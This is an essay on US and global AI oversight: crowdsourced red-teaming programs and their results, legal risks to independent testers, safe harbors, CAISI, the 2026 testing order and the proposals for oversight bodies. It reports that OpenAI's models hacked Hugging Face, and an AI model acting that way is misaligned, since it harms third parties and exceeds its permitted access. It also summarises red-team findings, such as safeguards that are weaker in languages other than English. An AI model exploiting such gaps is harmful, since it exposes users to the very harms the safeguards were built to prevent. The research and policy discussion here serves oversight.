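On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI, which required developers of the most powerful models to report their red-team test results to the government, but not to the public. Carnegie Mellon University's *Supporting NIST's Development of Guidelines on Red-teaming for Generative AI* (2024) quotes the order's instruction to NIST to develop "rigorous standards for extensive red-team testing". But the order defined red-teaming as often done "in collaboration with developers of AI", and it offered nothing to testers whom developers had not invited.

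In May 2024 NIST launched its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) program, and that fall it worked with Humane Intelligence on a public pilot. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), which Chowdhury co-wrote, reports that any US resident aged 18 or over could join and that 457 people enrolled. The testers tried to make applications spoil television plots, give unsuitable food advice or recommend impossible journeys. These were harmless stand-ins for more serious failures. A spoiler, for instance, represented private or dangerous information.

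Five organizations submitted seven applications, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The pilot compared red-teaming with two other methods, a fixed list of questions and ordinary use by volunteers. NIST (2025) gives risk scores out of 10 for three of the applications, with higher scores meaning more risk:

| Application | Fixed questions | Red-teaming | Ordinary use |
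|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Each method produced the worst score for a different application. Three cases from a pilot are weak evidence, but they support the critics' view that red-teaming should be one test among several. Judging was difficult here too. In the first round of assessments, trained annotators could not tell whether an application had broken its rules in 111 of 741 judgments.

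A second exercise followed in October 2024 at CAMLIS, a conference on machine learning and information security in Arlington, Virginia. Kennedy and colleagues describe how two teams, chosen from the 30 best performers in the online pilot, tested products from four companies. The teams also tried using NIST's list of generative AI risks to guide their testing. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, summarizing an August 2025 WIRED article, reports that around 40 participants found 139 new ways past the products' safeguards. Some protections were weaker in languages other than English, and participants found parts of NIST's list too vague to use.

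The report on this second exercise never came out. One participant confirmed this in a blog post, *unofficial publication* (2025), noting that it was January 2025 and inviting readers to "draw your own conclusions". People familiar with the matter told WIRED that officials had held the report back to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. NIST and the Commerce Department declined to comment, so this account of the motive depends on unnamed sources, and a former NIST employee said that publishing such work had been very difficult under Biden as well. Whatever the motive, the sponsor could still decide whether to publish, even though it was now a government department instead of a company.

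President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, which ended the reporting requirement. Interest in the method continued. The Decoder noted that the administration's July 2025 AI action plan called for much the same kind of testing, but also for NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its risk framework. NIST published its report on the online pilot in November 2025 and lists a manual for planning ARIA-style evaluations dated September 18, 2026. The Defense Department also had Humane Intelligence run a crowdsourced exercise on AI in military medicine. According to CDO Magazine, the department expected the exercise to produce test data for judging future vendors.

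Foreign governments backed the largest later events. In March and April 2025, the company Gray Swan ran a month-long online contest with the UK's AI Security Institute to test AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions. Participants made 1.8 million attempts to attack 22 models and won $171,800 in prizes (Gray Swan, 2025). Of those attempts, 62,000 succeeded, or about 3.4%, but attackers can keep trying. As at DEF CON, the organizers hid the models' identities during the contest.

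Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) held a multilingual exercise covering nine countries with Humane Intelligence in late 2024, and a second challenge in 2026. IMDA's *SG AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026 Key Observations* (2026) describes one comparison in which testers took more than an hour to extract protected information in English but succeeded immediately in Khmer. With Haupt's observation and the Arlington results, this is fairly consistent evidence that testing mainly in English misses faults, and it is the strongest argument for recruiting testers widely.

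### The legal risk of testing without an invitation

Everyone at these events had permission to test the systems. Chowdhury told Representative Bonamici that ethical hackers often first ask the company to fix a flaw and are then "silenced with threats of litigation". Her examples came from computer security, and she named no AI tester who had been sued, but she wrote that she expected the same problems to arise in AI testing.

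The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main federal anti-hacking law, forbids accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding the access one has been given. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that people who are entitled to see information do not violate the act merely by using it for an improper purpose. Someone who types test questions into a public chatbot from their own account is therefore probably not committing a federal crime. A tester who enters a part of the system that the company has closed off has much less protection. In 2022 the Justice Department told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the act.

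Chowdhury welcomed that policy but identified three gaps in it and in similar reforms. One was that the protections did not explicitly cover AI. This matters because they are written for security flaws, and a chatbot that gives worse advice to women doesn't have one in the usual sense.

The second gap was that a policy for prosecutors does not stop private lawsuits, which she considered one of the greatest risks. Less than six weeks after the hearing, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published research on hate speech on the platform, partly under the CFAA. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024. By then the center had spent eight months on a legal defense that a graduate student would struggle to pay for.

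Federal reforms also leave state laws unchanged, and Chowdhury wrote that state laws are often vaguer. In 2021 a newspaper reporter found teachers' Social Security numbers in the publicly viewable code of a Missouri state website and told the state before publishing. The governor called for the reporter to be prosecuted, but the local prosecutor brought no charges.

Zoe Lofgren had tried to change the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act before. After Aaron Swartz, an activist facing federal charges for downloading academic articles in bulk, died in 2013, she and the Republican Jim Sensenbrenner introduced a bill named after him. She told the hearing that "large vested interests" had opposed it. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she now suggested a narrower version, in which non-commercial testers would register with the government instead of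 needing a license. Chowdhury called this "a great start", provided that someone checked that the work was non-commercial.

That line would be hard to draw. Bogdan Kulynych took prize money for his entry in Twitter's bias bounty, and many security researchers live on such payments. Registration would also do little to protect people who find a fault by accident, as Colin Madland did with Twitter's photo previews.

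Copyright law adds a separate risk. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 (DMCA) bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, which include software. Every three years the Librarian of Congress, advised by the Copyright Office, grants exemptions, and one already covered security research. In the 2024 round, researchers asked for another exemption for studying bias and other harmful behavior in generative AI, and the Justice Department's computer crime section supported the idea. The Copyright Office recommended against it that October. It accepted that the research was valuable but found too little evidence that section 1201 was the obstacle. Much of the testing did not involve breaking a lock, and the obstacles came from the companies' control of their platforms. The Office suggested that Congress or other agencies might be better placed to act.

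The refusal was a setback, but its reasoning helps testers somewhat because it implies that ordinary prompting does not violate section 1201. It also shifts attention to the terms of service, since a company can close an account without going to court. Midjourney, for example, banned the artist Reid Southen after he showed that its image generator could reproduce scenes from well-known films.

### Safe harbors and flaw reports

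In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Shayne Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to protect good-faith testers with two safe harbors. Under the legal one, companies would promise not to sue over research that follows the rules for disclosing flaws. Under the technical one, they would promise not to suspend researchers' accounts. Because a company might favor friendly researchers, Longpre and colleagues proposed letting independent bodies such as universities decide who qualifies, or at least giving suspended users a fair appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support.

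Companies can make both promises without waiting for Congress, which makes them more practical than reforming the CFAA. They are also weaker, because a company's promise does not bind a state prosecutor or another firm whose data turn up in the test, and a new owner could withdraw it.

Company policies gave outside testers only partial protection. OpenAI's bug bounty, launched in April 2023, protected people who reported security holes but excluded problems with the content of its models' responses. In 2024, Anthropic began paying people who found certain ways around its models' safeguards, at first by invitation. Google's October 2025 AI bounty still excluded harmful content, directing those reports to its ordinary feedback channels. In January 2026 HackerOne, the platform that had hosted Twitter's bias bounty, published a standard safe-harbor statement for AI research that companies can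 adopt.

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre and another large group of researchers, covers what happens after someone finds a flaw. Many AI models share training methods and data, so a flaw in one often exists in others, but a tester who reports it to one company has no routine way to alert the rest. They proposed a standard report form, disclosure programs that accept more than security bugs and protect the people who use them, and a central body to pass reports to every affected developer. Software security has had similar arrangements for decades. Chowdhury had suggested something similar when she told Bonamici that testers needed shared repositories for their findings.

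Europe has gone further on legal protection. Under the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, developers of the most advanced models give selected outside evaluators free access and promise not to sue them over their tests or findings, as long as they respect users' data and the company's disclosure policy. In the United States, the White House accord provides for auditors whom the companies hire. California's SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers at their company, but it doesn't protect outsiders who report them.

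## The proposed national and global oversight bodies

Auditors and testers can only report what they find, so someone in government has to understand their reports and decide what to do about them. Chowdhury's last two recommendations were for institutions that could help, one national and one global. She expected the objection that oversight slows companies down. She told the committee that "brakes help you drive faster" because people are comfortable at high speed only if they know they can stop.

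### Whether governance helps innovation

When Representative Valerie Foushee of North Carolina asked her to explain, Chowdhury said she had helped Fortune 500 companies adopt AI, and that when they gave up on a system, "99% of the time" it was because they could not trust or predict its results. According to the transcript from the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, she said the companies did not know whether they would be breaking the law, or even what breaking it would mean, and that standards and laws would show them where they could safely experiment.

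This is plausible, and Chowdhury had seen such decisions firsthand, but it is one consultant's recollection. She cited no records for the 99%, which sounds like a figure of speech. Companies that hire an adviser on responsible AI probably worry about it more than others do. Her consulting also predated ChatGPT, after which American companies adopted generative AI quickly even though Congress passed no general AI law. Her answer is better evidence that businesses want clear rules than that they need a new institution.

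Matheny said that government testing had made consumers trust American medicines and aircraft, which helped those industries lead the world. But Brian Babin of Texas said he had seen "overregulation" drive growth overseas, and he preferred standards that industry helps write. As an example, Murdick said that after the United States restricted satellite dealings with China, Japanese and European companies developed satellites that fell outside the American rules and took a larger share of the market.

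These histories are compatible because drug and aircraft testing gives buyers information about a product, whereas the satellite rules only limited sales. Chowdhury's argument is convincing for oversight that produces information customers value, but much less so for rules that just add costs or close markets.

Chowdhury had called trustworthiness "the real competitive advantage", but Obernolte disliked the word "trustworthy" and preferred measurable properties. Companies can hardly compete on a quality that nobody can measure. But measurable properties need metrics, and someone has to develop them, so his objection supports having at least a scientific body that measures AI systems.

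### The Office of Responsible Use of Technology

In her written testimony to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, Chowdhury proposed a central office with five tasks. It would lend staff and services to existing agencies. A housing regulator, for instance, may know discrimination law well but have nobody who can test a tenant-screening algorithm. The office would also promote compatible approaches to licensing and oversight, research the effects of AI on Americans, share good practices among agencies, and present a unified US position on responsible technology at home and abroad.

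Chowdhury's written summary calls the proposed office a "technology oversight body", but at the hearing she called it "non-regulatory". The second description fits its tasks better, because none gives it the power to inspect a company, demand its data or fine it. She did not propose a budget or say which department the office would belong to.

Chowdhury's two foreign models differ in their ties to enforcement. Britain's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, on whose board she sat, advised the government and regulated nobody. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency cannot fine anyone either, but its specialists help the European Commission enforce the Digital Services Act, so companies have good reason to cooperate with them. An American office would have depended on other agencies to act on its advice. The British model also proved fragile. The government disbanded the center's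 advisory board in September 2023 and renamed the center five months later.

The office's work on licensing depended on agencies licensing some AI systems, and the committee had not decided whether they should. Zoe Lofgren explained that a license gives permission in advance, whereas registration tells the government who is operating so that it can oversee them and prevent harm. She worried that Congress knew too little to design a licensing system and that agencies would make mistakes because the technology was moving so fast. Chowdhury opposed "overly onerous" licensing but did not choose between licensing and registration.

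Matheny's proposals included something close to registration, in which companies would report very large training runs, such as those using more than 10<sup>26</sup> (a hundred trillion trillion) operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order adopted the same threshold for its short-lived reporting requirement.

### What Chowdhury asked for in December 2023

Biden's order gave much of the technical work to NIST, and Chowdhury changed her request accordingly. In December 2023 she testified about the order to a House Oversight subcommittee. The House hearing record lists her as the minority witness, meaning the Democrats had invited her. In *White House Policy on AI*, she did not repeat the proposal for a new office. "Simply put, support NIST," she wrote, noting that Britain had set aside £100 million for its own AI Safety Institute.

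The Commerce Department had just announced an American AI Safety Institute. Chowdhury insisted that it stay at NIST because a scientific measurement body would provide evidence about which risks to address first. She also wanted it to cover bias, discrimination and effects on society as well as future dangers. In June she had told Rich McCormick that an algorithm was wrongly keeping people of color off kidney transplant lists, and that a "Terminator" was very far away.

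Chowdhury was right that the present harms were real, but the other risks arrived sooner than her answer implied. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, whose chief executive had testified beside her. An institute that covered both present harms and these other risks, as she proposed in December, would have been better prepared than one that covered either alone.

Chowdhury also proposed a minimum standard for the government's own use of AI. An agency would have to show that a system performed better than an equal investment in improving its existing process. It would also measure the system's effects on people, using metrics designed with NIST, and test it for bias in the setting where it would operate. She based the idea on *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled that an employer's tests could be unlawful because of their discriminatory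 effect, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate. The standard would have given the institute practical work across the government, much like that of the office she had described in June.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute opened at NIST, and Congress provided up to $10 million for it in 2024, less than a tenth of the British sum. That August, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release.

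In September 2024 the Science Committee approved several AI bills. Obernolte's AI Advancement and Reliability Act would have given a center of this kind at NIST a basis in law and a new name. Another bill would have required NIST to add flaws in AI systems to the national database of software vulnerabilities, a proposal similar to the shared repositories Chowdhury had wanted for testers. Neither bill became law before that Congress ended.

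Obernolte and Ted Lieu, who had both questioned the witnesses in June 2023, led a bipartisan House task force that included Foushee. In December 2024, the task force published a report with 89 recommendations and favored letting existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields. That approach fit Chowdhury's plan for an office to assist them, since agencies with separate responsibilities would need shared expertise, but the report did not lead Congress to create one.

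In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told the center to focus on security risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The center stayed at NIST, as Chowdhury had asked, but its new instructions left out discrimination and the other everyday harms.

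CAISI gained wider access to models in May 2026, when Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let it test their systems before release, and OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated their agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. Insurance Journal reported that the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The center gave the government technical capacity it had lacked in 2023, but that capacity was insecure because no law established the center and the companies took part voluntarily. Chris Fall became its director after officials reportedly forced out Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his starting.

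### The 2026 testing order

Alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at finding computer security weaknesses, pushed the White House further. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Trump postponed signing a broader order in May because he disliked "certain aspects" of it. The delay reportedly followed calls from technology leaders and David Sacks, his former AI adviser.

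Under the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, officials develop a classified set of tests for a model's hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides whether the model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model". If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, which the government helps to select. NIST, which Chowdhury had wanted at the center of such work, has only a consulting role.

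The order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing. It also tells the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, including under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. It contains no exception for good-faith testers, although the Justice Department already had a separate policy against charging them.

In August the administration went through the resulting framework with leading companies but chose not to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*).

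Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that the framework applied to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either condition. It appeared to exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. These include the Chinese models that most worry US officials. The exclusion spares smaller developers a review, but some of them feared that customers would prefer models that seemed to have government approval.

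The framework is hard to see as truly voluntary. Forlini noted that in June the government had effectively taken Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market by placing them under export controls, then worked with the company on their security before making them available again. Developers that know this have a strong incentive to volunteer. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that generally favors light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Lofgren had feared that officials would license AI before they understood it. The 2026 process carries some of that risk, and its criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot check them.

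Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, argued that AI oversight "belongs in a civilian agency, where it can be seen and questioned". Her bill, which would put oversight of the most advanced models under civilian leadership, is closer to Chowdhury's position than the June order is. Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a test for dangerous hacking skills could help attackers. But that does not explain why the public cannot know which models qualify for review or who gets early access.

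### The White House task force

On October 4, 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI policy. Its heads are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to Ruberry's *Trump unveils AI task force* (2026). The members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks. They have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on what the federal government should be responsible for. Trump did not say what powers the group would have, according to The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

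The idea of bringing scattered federal work together resembles Chowdhury's proposed office, but the two respond to different concerns. Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026) refers in its headline to the danger Babin had raised. In Curi's interview *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026), co-chair Scott Kupor argued that fixed legislation would soon be obsolete and said that agencies might end up regulating AI in their own areas. Such a division would create the need for shared staff and compatible rules that Chowdhury had described.

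Kupor and other officials also have high expectations for the outside audits that companies have promised to arrange under the White House accord. They believe that reporting the results to corporate boards has consequences under securities law serious enough to rival government oversight. Directors who ignore bad results might face angry shareholders, but securities law protects investors, and a fault can harm the public without costing investors money.

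The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and commissioned a report from the president's science advisers. In *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, Gold (2026) listed the three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure; biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses; and "model control and accountability". The task force's own report is due in February 2027. The table compares the federal arrangements in place by December 2026 with the five tasks Chowdhury had listed.

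| Chowdhury's task | CAISI | June 2026 order and framework | White House task force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend staff and expertise to agencies | Model testing, mostly for security | Joint reviews by several agencies | No such service announced |
| Promote compatible licensing and oversight | Voluntary agreements with companies | Voluntary review; no mandatory licensing | May recommend how to divide regulation |
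| Research effects on Americans | Studies mainly what models can do | Tests hacking abilities | Report on security, biology and model control |
| Spread good practice | Develops standards and testing methods | Criteria secret | Coordinates senior officials for 120 days |
| Give the country one voice | Main contact for industry | None | Intended to unite a divided administration |

The largest gap is research on how AI affects people who apply for jobs, loans or medical care. The government built up its ability to test what models can do, but the office Chowdhury proposed would also have studied what happens to people when companies use those models on them. It was also still unclear who was responsible for model reviews. Nolan described the reviews as the work of officials from several agencies, while Curi placed them within the Commerce Department.

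The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, goes far beyond anything Chowdhury requested. It would create a Department of Artificial Intelligence, pause the development of advanced AI, and outlaw superintelligent systems and others with certain warning traits. Sanders and Casar want a department because they think companies should stop building the most powerful AI, whereas Chowdhury wanted an office to help agencies oversee AI as companies continued to build it. The bill had not become law by that December.

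### The global body

Chowdhury had argued for international oversight in an April 2023 article for WIRED. She told the committee that it outlined "an IAEA for AI". The International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites under agreements with governments and can report violations to the United Nations Security Council. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested a similar body for AI in May 2023.

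Chowdhury's written testimony set five criteria for a global body. It should deal only with the biggest problems that cross borders, and its members should be governments, civil society groups and companies. It should also promote human flourishing, design solutions rather than merely "admire the problem", and have some power of enforcement "where appropriate". In her spoken summary, she asked for American participation in global oversight but did not mention founding an organization.

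Chowdhury asked, "What is the climate change of AI?" to decide which problems qualify. She meant problems too big for one company or country to solve. When Haley Stevens of Michigan asked for examples, Chowdhury named the integrity of information, threats to democratic institutions, child sexual abuse material and radicalization.

The test helps keep local problems off a global agenda, but some of her examples suit an international body better than others. Governments broadly agree that child sexual abuse material is a crime, but they disagree deeply about what counts as disinformation or extremism, and an authoritarian government could use an "information integrity" rule against its critics. Chowdhury also wanted the body to respect national sovereignty, which limits what it could enforce in such cases. Giving companies seats is another problem because they would help run the body that enforced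 rules against them.

One weakness of the nuclear comparison is that inspectors can count and seal nuclear material, but anyone with a copy of an AI model can duplicate it. Large computing centers are easier to find, so inspection might work for the biggest training runs. It would do little to stop people from making abusive images with a small model on a home computer.

An advisory body appointed by the United Nations secretary-general considered an international AI agency in its 2024 report but decided not to recommend one at that stage. In August 2025 the General Assembly instead created a scientific panel and a yearly dialogue on AI governance. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals and summarize research without prescribing policy. Like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the panel assesses evidence but does not enforce rules. The dialogue gives governments, companies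 and civil society a place to talk, as Chowdhury wanted, but it cannot bind any of them.

American policy moved away from global governance of AI in 2025. In her December 2023 testimony, Chowdhury had asked Congress to pay for American researchers to take part in global governance meetings and for public-interest projects that other countries could use. The United States sponsored the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024, and that November it hosted the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes. But the Trump administration declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that September Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected centralized control and global governance of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly appointed the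 members of the scientific panel by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against.
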